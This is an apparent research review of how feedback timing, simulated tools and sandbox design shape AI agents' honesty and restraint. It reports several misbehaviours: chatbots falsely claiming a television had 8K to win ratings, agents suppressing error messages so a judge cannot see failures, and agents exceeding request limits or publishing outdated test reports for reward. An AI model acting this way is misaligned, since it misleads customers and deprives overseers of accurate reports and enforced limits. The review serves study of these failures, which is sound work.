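During training, Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the judge. It compared conversations with the chatbots of two shops and chose the more satisfactory service. A smaller model was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons to be a better chatbot. With *immediate feedback*, the judge compared the conversations as soon as they ended. With hindsight, it compared them after the simulated customer had made a decision and a world model, here a language model, had predicted the outcome. *Partial hindsight* gave the judge limited information of the kind a real customer would learn after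 a purchase, such as whether the product met the requirement. *Oracle hindsight* gave the judge all the facts, including those about products the customer had not bought.

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that its judge rated highly even though it misled customers. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.95 or 0.97, depending on the training algorithm, but its true utility was −0.51 with DPO and −0.71 with PPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from newly written answers. PPO therefore searches more actively for high ratings, which apparently led the chatbot to more dishonest ways of earning them. Utility also kept falling as training continued, a sign that the episode was below its fidelity threshold. With partial hindsight, true utility was 0.18 under both algorithms.

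In one test conversation, two of three televisions had 8K resolution, and the resolution of the third, the cheapest, was not specified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the cheapest one had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the cheaper of the two 8K televisions.

### Why hindsight removes the incentive to mislead

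A judge with perfect foresight would not need to see the outcome. In the database example, a judge who knew the 50% risk could value the quick method correctly at step 20. The difficulty with advice is that the chatbot influences the forecast. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world, including whether the television really has 8K. Let $EU(s, z)$ be the expected utility of what the customer goes on to do. A rating given at once reflects what Liang and colleagues call the foresight value:

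$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the customer's belief about the world. The hindsight value replaces that belief with the world model's distribution $P^W$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

The developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. The chatbot's words still affect $z$, and through it what the customer buys, but they no longer affect the estimate of how good the purchase is. Raising the customer's hopes therefore raises the foresight value, but it raises the hindsight value only if it leads to a better decision.

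Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and 30% of televisions with unspecified resolution have 8K. Ignoring prices, a suitable set scores 1 and an unsuitable one −1. An honest chatbot says it does not know the resolution, so the customer buys nothing and the score is 0. A dishonest chatbot promises 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure of it, buys the set. The foresight value of the lie uses the customer's belief and is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, so immediate feedback rewards lying. Its hindsight value uses the actual 30% rate and is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so hindsight feedback rewards honesty.

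The researchers also proved that a simulation does not have to run forever. If every step's reward lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, stopping $N$ steps after the conversation changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

For rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still about 120 after 50 steps. The guarantee is strong only in the easy case, where later consequences are heavily discounted.

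### What real customers noticed

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and one with partial hindsight, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping task, chose questions to ask one of the chatbots, read its prepared answers and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

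| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company comparing satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no reason to choose the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, this first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the customer actually did.

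The participants were real, but they spent none of their own money and covered only ten shopping scenarios. They also judged finished chatbots, after a language model had supplied all the training feedback. In a separate check, that model's preferences matched those of most human participants in every scenario, though there were only ten. The study is good evidence that people can rate bad advice highly before they see its consequences. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the training feedback came from people, whose reactions to disappointment vary.

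Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. The researchers trained the models only on shopping conversations, then ran general tests of whether the models invent facts. On one set of these tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A world model makes mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort them because what it writes to the customer can't affect them. They replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own model, which is a tenth the size. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

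The argument rules out persuasion but not bias. Suppose the world model in the television example estimates that 60% of the unspecified sets have 8K, when the true share is 30%. The hindsight value of the lie is then $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. This is higher than the honest answer's value of 0, so training again teaches the chatbot to promise 8K. If the estimate were 40%, the lie's value would be −0.2, which is still inaccurate but lower than the honest answer's. The ranking reverses only when the error moves the estimate across the break-even point of 50%.

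This may be why a weak simulator did so well in a shop, where the outcome often depends on one fact about one product. Random errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but consistent errors do not. Training reinforces whatever the simulator overrates, so the chatbot can benefit from a consistent error without knowing about it. The experiment used a less accurate world model but did not give it a consistent bias. An agent moving databases would be a harder test, since a simulator that put the risk of failure at 5% instead of 50% would rate skipping the backup as the better choice every time. Liang and colleagues expect that processes with many stages will need more adaptive simulations than theirs.

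Better simulation would not fix every fault of partial hindsight. In one reported failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the more expensive one did. The customer bought that one and it met the requirement, so a judge who learned only about the purchase had no reason to object. The true utility was 0.81, because a suitable machine was available for less. Liang and colleagues describe the chatbot as withholding information, but its statement was false. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper machine.

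### Judges who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what training does when a judge sees only part of a trajectory. They compare the trajectory's true return with the return the judge expects from the visible part. *Overestimation* is the amount by which the judge's expected return is too high, and *underestimation* is the amount by which it is too low. They average each over the trajectories a policy produces, then compare the policy that results from training with the policy that has the highest true return.

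A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the judge's overestimation and looks better as a result. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the judge's underestimation but actually achieves less, because it spends effort making its good work visible.

In the main example, an agent installs software while the judge reads only a log of its commands. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, which makes a failed installation look the same in the log as one that was never attempted. A judge who usually assumes that no output means no attempt prefers this log to one showing an error, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. A more suspicious judge removes this incentive but creates another problem. In a companion example, successful installations produce no output by default, and a distrustful judge teaches the agent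 to print long logs that the judge would rather not read, which is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must appear when training on partial views prefers a policy that is not truly best over the one that is. They assume that the same events always look the same to the judge. The core of the argument is short. Write $J$ for a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average return as the judge sees it. Then

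$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}.$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

The same definitions apply to an early cutoff, since the judge can't see anything after it. In the database example, a judge at step 20 who expects no later trouble overestimates the quick method by 10 points on average and prefers it for that reason. This meets the definition of deceptive inflation even though the agent has concealed nothing, because the definition doesn't require intent to deceive, only that the judge be too optimistic about what it can't see.

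One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge could not see, so it can interpret the judge's choices correctly. Lang and colleagues tested this in small simulations with an artificial judge, and it led to the best action in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal how large a penalty the judge would give for suppression. The method also requires a precise account of what the judge believes, which nobody has for a real rater reading thousands of lines of log.

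### Quitting early and persisting too long

An agent also learns when to stop from the length of its training episodes, even if no judge scores them. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), Dang, Just and Jia trained versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,000 transcripts of a stronger model completing tasks in a command-line terminal. Every version used the same transcripts, cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens depending on the version. The researchers gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work.

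| Training cutoff (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

The agent with the shortest training tended to give up after an error. In one task, a bug in a web scraper corrupted its output file. After seeing the bug's effects, this agent never recovered. It dismissed the result as acceptable, edited a report based on the file instead of the file itself, or spent its remaining steps on an unrelated error. It may have learned this habit directly from the cutoff. Cutting a long transcript removes its ending, so the only endings left in the 4,000-token version came from tasks the stronger model had finished quickly.

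The agent with the longest training had the opposite fault on the same task. In its failed attempts, it often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then either kept correcting it or broke the program. On a text-editing task, the 8,000-token agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 steps per run, while the 16,000-token agent succeeded in three and averaged 23.

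There is less evidence for persisting too long than for quitting early. It comes mainly from a few tasks, and Dang and colleagues warn that a difference of one or two successes in eight is within the noise. Successful runs also became longer on average, from 10.8 steps at the 12,000-token cutoff to 12.7 at 16,000, but part of that increase could come from solving tasks that need long runs. For example, only the 16,000-token version solved one maze task, and it took about 21 steps. The researchers offer a theory of why the benefits of longer training level off, but say it does not explain the excessive persistence.

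All of this is evidence about capability, but how Dang and colleagues counted recoveries also bears on alignment. They counted a success as a recovery if the agent met an error on the way, and their list of errors includes denied permissions. Getting past a denied permission is usually part of the job in a test terminal, but in a company's systems someone may have set the limit deliberately. An agent that learns persistence from long transcripts also needs to learn which obstacles to leave alone, and the study did not measure whether agents learned this.

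### Lengthening episodes in stages

To get the benefits of long episodes with less time and compute, a developer can start with short ones and lengthen them. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *KLong* with a 106-billion-parameter model that reproduces machine-learning research. A full attempt, in which the model reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, can take about 12 hours. They considered reinforcement learning on full attempts infeasible, so they stopped every attempt after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. A judge model scored the code against a list of criteria for the paper.

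The score on PaperBench, a test of this skill, rose from 55.9 before reinforcement learning to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after its three stages. The last stage, at six hours, added more than the first two combined. But each stage also added training, and Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a model that had six hours from the start, so we can't tell how much the gradual extension contributed.

A better-controlled experiment on school mathematics shows why starting with short tasks can help. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) linked problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next, and rewarded only the final answer. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. Training only on chains of that length brought no improvement, because the model almost never earned a reward. Training only on single problems, or on a random mixture of lengths with the same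 amount of computing, did not help with the long chains either. Lengthening the chains one problem at a time raised accuracy to 9.8% on five-problem chains, and from 6.7% to 18.8% on four-problem chains.

Dang and colleagues saw a similar benefit in imitation. Training first on 8,000 tokens and then on 16,000 raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 123, although the two-stage model also trained on some of the data more times. Keeping only the three quarters of the longer transcripts that were most predictable to the model raised the number to 126, so most of the gain came without selecting transcripts.

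In the mathematics experiment, a correct answer is equally good in a short or long chain, and the early stages taught nothing that the model later had to unlearn. When harm is delayed, early stages can teach bad habits. If the database agent trained with cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 steps, the first two stages would reward skipping the backup. The third would have to reverse that habit, but by then the agent might make backups so rarely that training would have hardly any careful attempts to reinforce. With cutoffs of 15, 30 and 45 steps, no stage would correct the habit.

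KLong's schedule also stops attempts before the work is finished. The researchers had first trained the model on overlapping pieces of very long transcripts, which lengthened its average attempt from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Even the six-hour limit therefore cut off a typical attempt, and a mistake that surfaced in the eighth hour could not lower the reward. Early on, they also disabled the tool for ending a task, which kept the agent from quitting too soon but gave it no practice in deciding when its work was finished.

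## Qwen-AgentWorld: skills learned from simulated tools

In the shopping experiments, the simulator only had to predict how a purchase turned out. A simulator for an agent that uses tools has to respond to every action, sometimes for dozens of turns, and keep each response consistent with the earlier ones. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, published in June 2026, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained agents on such responses and then tested them outside the simulation. The results are task-completion scores, so they are evidence about skill.

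### How a language model plays the environment

In these simulated episodes, a second language model reads the agent's command or tool call and writes the output in place of real software. At turn $t$, it predicts the next observation as

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

where $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are all the observations and actions so far, and $c$ is a prompt describing the environment. The prompt lists the operations the agent can use and may give the starting state, such as the installed software. It can also direct the simulation. One example specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs a large software library, the simulator should show the download finishing and the installation then failing, and a later check should show a full disk.

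The simulator has no real disk behind its replies, so it has to work out the current state from the conversation. This is hard when an action leaves no visible trace. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes report.txt. The deletion may print nothing, but an attempt to read it many turns later should produce an error.

The Qwen team trained its simulators on more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines and Android phones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a judge model scored each predicted reply against the real one. The simulator began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the replies more accurate. The team reduced the problem by using programs to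 check some replies and by requiring an exact match wherever only one output was correct.

To measure fidelity, the team had GPT-5.2 compare predicted replies with real ones in 2,170 cases and rate the predictions on five qualities, including format, factual accuracy and consistency. The team converted the average rating to a 0–100 scale. The larger simulator, with 397 billion parameters, scored 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 50.8. Search engines were the hardest to simulate, and no model scored above 38 on them.

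The team emphasises that simulation can cover settings that are hard to run for real, such as irreversible operations and private company systems, and can create difficulties on demand. It puts less emphasis on saving money.

### Two simulators for one agent

One experiment used tasks for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Wei and colleagues attacked in their safety tests. From a small number of real OpenClaw sessions, the Qwen team generated 4,000 simulated environments by changing the files and accounts and by rewording or combining the tasks. For each task, it also generated a list of conditions that the finished work should meet, and used that list to determine the reward. It then trained copies of Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized model, in episodes of up to 50 turns. One copy was trained with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator and another with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, which had not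 been trained on OpenClaw data.

| Simulator | Fidelity score | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent before this training) | – | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.7 | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Only the better simulator clearly helped on both benchmarks. This would make sense if practice goes from useful to harmful when a simulator's fidelity score falls below a threshold somewhere near 50.8.

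But two data points are too few to locate a threshold. If the gain rose linearly with the fidelity score, it would be zero at about 50.9 on QwenClawBench and 47.4 on Claw-Eval. These estimates differ, and there is no reason to think the relationship is linear. The experiment also never clearly went below the threshold, because neither simulator demonstrably made the agent worse. A fall of 0.1 points is too small to count as harm.

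The fidelity score is also an imperfect guide to these tasks. The team measured it on seven other kinds of environment, not on OpenClaw, and simulators with similar scores on this test can score differently on another. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 predictions and scored whether the predicted state was correct, not whether the reply resembled the right one. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on the Qwen team's test (56.4 and 56.6), but they succeeded in 14.5% and 20.0% of cases on GlobeBench. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6%. The comparison did not include the 397-billion-parameter simulator.

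A better experiment would have the agent practice with several versions of one simulator, saved at different stages of the simulator's training so that they differed mainly in fidelity. It would test the agent at several points during its practice with each version.

### What the simulator knows

In another experiment, agents practised with simulated tools for services such as GitHub, Notion and a Postgres database. If an agent asks who can edit a document, a simulator without that information has to invent an answer, and may contradict it ten turns later. The Qwen team therefore tried giving the simulator extra instructions that summarised the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and described the final state that would count as success. The instructions also told the simulator to cause difficulties, including tool errors and incomplete results.

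| Agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without the extra instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with the extra instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Tool Decathlon covers 32 applications and MCPMark has 127 tasks. Both use programs to check the agent's results. The team concludes that without the instructions the simulator was too noisy to produce any gain. That fits Tool Decathlon, where the score fell by less than one point, better than MCPMark, where it rose by three points. The small fall on Tool Decathlon is the closest these experiments come to showing harm from a poor simulator.

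The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of describing the hidden state. The agent may have improved because the replies became more accurate, or because it had more practice at recovering from errors. Long and colleagues provide some separate evidence on accuracy. They gave a simulator an explicit record of the current state and a reference book compiled from past sessions, then repeated an agent's simulated actions in the real text game. More of the actions were still valid there than when the simulator worked from a prompt alone. This shows that better information makes a simulator more faithful, but it doesn't show that agents learn more from a more faithful simulator.

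Models can simulate a tool inaccurately even when they have complete information. *EnvSimBench* gave seven general-purpose models the full state of a small software environment and the code of the tool in use, then asked them to predict the tool's reply and the new state. The models got the state right at least 97% of the time when an action changed nothing, 36% to 72% of the time when it changed one field, and at most 4% of the time when it changed five. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since roughly a quarter of the failures on actions with three or more changes involved a value the model could not have known, such as a clock time. Reasoning before answering made little difference for most of the models.

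For four of the models, at least half of the wrong states after these larger changes came with exactly the right reply. The agent then has no sign of the error until a later reply depends on the wrong state. Some models also invented rules. In one case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings spaced nearly twelve days apart. One simulator rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and three others rejected valid latitudes. Training on such replies could teach an agent to work around limits that don't exist.

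### A habit from the search snippets

For search, the Qwen team used its simulator to generate 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contained a ranking of smartphones from 2029, with real brands but made-up models. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. It also can't mistake the made-up facts for facts about the real world.

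The team tested the agents on WideSearch, where they fill in tables with information from the real web. The score combines the share of correct entries the agent finds with the share of its entries that are correct. Practising only in fictional worlds raised the 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3. A much larger agent, which started at 70.1, gained 3.9 points. A copy of the smaller agent that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps, compared with 50.3 for the agent trained in simulation.

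Both agents went from about 5 searches per trajectory to about 3.5, apparently because they wrote better queries. But simulated training increased the number of times the agent opened a page to extract its full text from 2.5 to 4.0, while live training reduced it to 1.5. The difference came from the simulator's instructions, which required search result snippets to "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open pages to finish the task. Real snippets often contained enough information, so the agent trained on them learned to skip that step.

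The paper presents the page counts as part of its WideSearch comparison, which suggests that the habit carried over to the real web along with the skill. However, it isn't entirely clear whether the counts come from that test or from the training episodes. If they come from training, they show what the model learned in the simulator but not how much of it carried over.

Opening more pages probably helps on WideSearch, where a missing entry lowers the score and an unnecessary page does not. But in deployment, every page takes time and may cost money. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that training in simulation had worked better, and might not notice that the agent was opening more than twice as many pages as the one trained on the live web.

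### Randomised worlds and designed ones

Robotics has a standard defence against habits that fit only the simulator. As *SimEX* (2026) explains, a simulator can't exactly reproduce what a robot perceives or how objects behave when they touch, so a controller that works in simulation may fail on the physical machine. With *domain randomisation*, engineers don't look for one perfect setting. They vary friction, weight, lighting and other properties from episode to episode, and train the controller to do well on average:

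$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one combination of settings, $P$ is the distribution the engineers draw it from, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward with those settings. A robot hand that practises with both slippery and sticky objects can't rely on one value of friction, so it has to learn a grip that works for both or adjust when an object starts to slide. If the range of settings is wide enough, the real world may behave like one more variation. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) credits this kind of randomisation with making it practical to train low-level robot control entirely in simulation.

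The Qwen team's changes to its simulated tools partly resemble domain randomisation, which tries to cover the range of real conditions. The team added occasional errors, partial results and operations that fail halfway, all of which make the environment less predictable. But it designed these changes to expose weaknesses in the agent, so they concentrate on difficult conditions, including some intended to be more extreme than those in deployment.

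The simulator was instructed to withhold complete answers from every search snippet, so whether a snippet was enough wasn't random. As in the coin game, two rules therefore lead to the same behaviour: always open the page, or open it only if the snippet isn't enough.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finding an answer and loses 0.1 for opening a page, and a share $q$ of snippets already contain the answer. Always opening the page earns 0.9. Opening it only when necessary earns an average of $1 - 0.1(1-q)$, or 0.95 if half of the snippets contain the answer. When $q = 0$, as the Qwen team intended, both rules earn 0.9, so training can't favor either one. Mixing in some snippets that contain the answer would reward the agent for checking the snippet before opening a page, but only if the reward penalizes opening pages, because otherwise both rules would always earn the same score.

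### Simulators compared with working software

Two earlier studies also found that agents could learn more from simulated software than from the real software. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate office applications and to judge whether each task had succeeded. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on tasks that used one application, then tested it on tasks that required two or three.

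| Agent | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After practice with the working software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After practice with the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The researchers credit the simulator's more helpful error messages. When an action failed, the working software returned a short, fixed notice, whereas the simulator could return a specific reason, such as a clash with a lunch break. The simulator had this information because its prompt included the test environment's data for each task.

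In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini both invent the screens of websites and phone apps and explore them. Smaller agents then learned to imitate its actions. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an agent trained this way succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% for an agent whose examples came from the actual test sites. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the rates were 8.6% and 4.7%. The researchers found that the actual sites often gave the explorer little to learn from, because searches returned nothing and some account pages required a login.

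Variety in the simulated screens may also have made the agent less dependent on particular layouts. When the researchers shuffled the layout of the WebArena pages, its success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for OS-Genesis, a method that collects its examples from the test sites. Neither success rate changed much on AndroidWorld. These success rates are very low by current standards. The agents also learned by imitating examples instead of seeking a reward, so they had little chance to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

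In all three comparisons, the simulator seems to have helped partly because it differed from the original environment, by withholding answers, explaining errors or filling pages that would have been empty. Higher fidelity is therefore not always better for learning a skill, and a single fidelity score can't distinguish helpful differences from harmful ones. The original environments in the two earlier studies were themselves simplified benchmarks, so neither study compared simulation with deployment.

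### Why task success doesn't show restraint

The Qwen team also trained a model only to predict an environment's next reply, with no agent work. The model then did better on all seven of the team's agent benchmarks, rising from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, for example. When its reasoning on command-line tasks included a prediction of what would happen next, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

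Better foresight could help an agent avoid harm, but only if the agent treats the harm as a reason to stop. An agent might correctly predict that a command will erase a colleague's files and run it anyway. Similarly, some of the models that controlled robots described a hazard accurately and still went ahead.

None of these three studies reports a separate measure of restraint. Most of their tests check whether the agent produced the right result, so an agent that also deletes files it should have left alone can score as well as one that doesn't. Developers sometimes use simulated settings for safety training or to test finished models, but these experiments did neither.

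Real tools also expose a lack of skill more reliably than a lack of restraint. If an agent learns the wrong format for a database query in a simulator, the real database rejects the query and the agent's score drops. But if it learns to search private folders for a password, the real file system may open the folders and let the agent complete the task. A high score on working software is therefore good evidence that the agent learned usable skills, but it can hide a lack of restraint.

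Simulators are particularly poor at predicting side effects, which are often what makes an action harmful. On average, the models tested by Saban and colleagues succeeded in 43.5% of cases when an action changed nothing, but only 5.1% when it changed something not named in the action. Most cases of the second kind also involved long histories, so side effects may not explain the whole difference. But the weakness still matters when an agent deletes a shared folder that a colleague's report depends on. If the simulator misses that dependency, the report still opens in training, and the agent loses no reward for deleting the folder.

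Simulators can also leave out the records that people would use to check an agent's work. In one *EnvSimBench* example, returning equipment should also create a log entry. Of the six models whose answers the paper describes, five omitted the entry and the other gave it the wrong identifier.

The difficulties that the Qwen team added could even make the agent less restrained. As with long transcripts, it may learn to persist without learning which obstacles it shouldn't try to get around. A simulator could include both temporary faults and deliberate denials of access, and reward the agent for stopping at a denial. To test whether that lesson transferred, researchers would need to give the agent real tools and tasks whose quickest solution requires access the user hasn't granted. They would then compare how often it used that solution before and after the simulated training, counting only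 tasks it had the skill to complete either way.

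## Rules and shortcuts learned in sandboxes

A sandbox can teach an agent skills, like those the Qwen team's agents gained, and also how to treat limits such as a spending cap or a withdrawn permission. In a real company, software enforces only some of these limits, and the rest depend on people following instructions. If a sandbox scores only the finished work, an agent can learn that the unenforced limits don't matter. A developer can instead include the limits in the score. The studies below count broken rules and unsafe actions, so they are evidence about alignment, but almost all compare one artificial setting with another.

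### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on tasks that reward breaking a stated rule. In one task, the agent must complete computing jobs, either on local machines or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service keeps accepting them past the limit, and the extra requests let the agent finish more jobs. In another task, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. The reward depends on the report, so the agent can score well by publishing an outdated one.

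In every task, the agent can reach the basic goal without breaking a rule, but at least one rule-breaking run earns more than any permitted run. Let $V_c^*$ be the highest reward for a permitted run and $V_s^*$ the highest for a run that breaks a rule. Task-only training uses these rewards as they stand. Safety training subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from any episode in which the agent broke a rule, even if it later put things right. The best permitted run then earns more than any other exactly when

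$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*.$$

Suppose the best run that follows the rules earns a reward of 0.7 and the best run that breaks them earns 1.0. If the checker catches every violation, any penalty above 0.3 makes following the rules the better strategy. If it catches only one in four, a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward for breaking the rules to 0.75, which is still more than 0.7. Shen used a penalty of 1 and a checker with a complete record of the agent's actions, which developers rarely have for real software.

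Under a tight request limit, task-only training raised the agent's average score for completed work from 0.68 to 0.91, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the agent broke a rule from 27% to 75%. The agent's work also improved when the instructions allowed more requests, so part of the gain was real skill. A developer who measured only output would have considered the training a success. In the repair task, the agent broke a rule in one of 48 attempts before training and in all 48 afterward, and its score for actual repairs fell from 0.93 to 0.21 even under looser rules.

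With the penalty, the agent broke the request limit in only 8% of attempts, and its work score of 0.69 was about the same as before training. When the instructions allowed more requests, the agent used them and its score reached 0.97, so it had not simply learned to make fewer requests regardless of the instructions.

An agent can learn to break rules even when only some of its training tasks reward it. Shen focuses on *profitable violations*, breaches that earned more than any permitted run could. When a quarter of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the agent committed profitable violations in 19% of request-limited attempts. With the same amount of training, the rate was 81% when all the tasks rewarded rule-breaking. After further training, the agent with a quarter of such tasks reached 98%. A low rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that a flawed task is harmless.

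The penalty also worked less well on an agent that had already learned to break rules. After more training with the penalty, such an agent broke the request limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 after more task-only training. An agent that had the penalty from the start broke it in four. The agents did not all have the same amount of training, but the difference suggests this habit is easier to prevent than to remove.

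### From new wording to new kinds of rule

Shen tested how far the restraint carried over, starting with 24 new request-limited tasks. The tasks used two wordings of the limit and several levels, including zero. When the limit was in force, the safety-trained agent committed a profitable violation in 1 of 288 attempts, compared with 10 for the untrained model and 135 for the task-only agent.

The next test gave each account its own request limit, whereas in training one limit had covered all the agent's accounts together. The agent was not allowed to use one account's spare requests on another. The safety-trained agent broke this rule in 15 of 96 attempts and profited in 3 of those. The total is a better measure of restraint, because a user whose limit was ignored may not care whether the agent gained by it.

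Other tests changed the kind of rule. In the *release tasks*, the agent completes a series of calculations and publishes the result, but the owner changes the requirements partway through, so an earlier test report or approval no longer counts. A harder version also withdraws permission to use an outside supplier and later restores it for some of the data. In a separate experiment, Shen trained agents only on software repair and tested them on allocating resources within a spending limit. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent broke a rule.

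| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Task-only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Request limit, all accounts together | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Resource limits | Request limit, each account separately | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Resource limits | Release with changing evidence rules | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Resource limits | Release with changing evidence rules and permissions | 58% | 55% | 44% |
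| Software repair | Resource allocation | 63% | 74% | 63% |

Restraint learned from resource limits carried over well to rules about evidence, but much less well when the agent also had to keep track of permissions. In the first test of the combined rules, on eight tasks, the safety-trained agent broke a rule in 3 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 of 16 for the task-only agent. The gap was smaller on 32 further tasks, where the safety-trained agent broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts and the task-only agent in 35 of 64.

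Shen also reworded the same evidence rules for four industries, changing the tool names but not the calculations or checks. The safety-trained agent finished without a breach in 88% of warehouse attempts and 83% of attempts in both finance and manufacturing, but in only 46% in public services. The untrained model managed 27% in public services, so the training still helped there. The new wording made a large difference in this test, though wording had made almost none in the request-limited tasks. In another test, where receiving an approval created new requirements, the safety-trained agent finished without a breach in 63% of attempts.

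The experiment on software repair showed the weakest transfer. The safety-trained agent broke no rules in 48 repair attempts, but in resource allocation it broke them as often as the untrained model. Shen counts this as protection carrying over, because profitable violations fell from 45% with task-only training to 27% with the penalty. The untrained model's rate was 32%, so the penalty seems to have prevented the harm that task-only training caused elsewhere, without making the agent much more restrained than the untrained model. That would still help a developer who was going to train on repair tasks anyway. The agents that began with resource limits had practised on two kinds of task rather than one, which may be why their restraint transferred better.

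The rules were in the instructions for every test, and the training and test environments were built the same way. Each comparison used one trained model per method, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if Shen repeated the training. There is good evidence that restraint can carry over between sandboxes, but it doesn't show what an agent would do with real tools or an unwritten rule.

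### Thirty-two cases from a real terminal

In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated hazards and reported a 28.91% safety gain on a real terminal task. A terminal lets a user control a computer by typing commands, so one careless command can delete files or expose private data.

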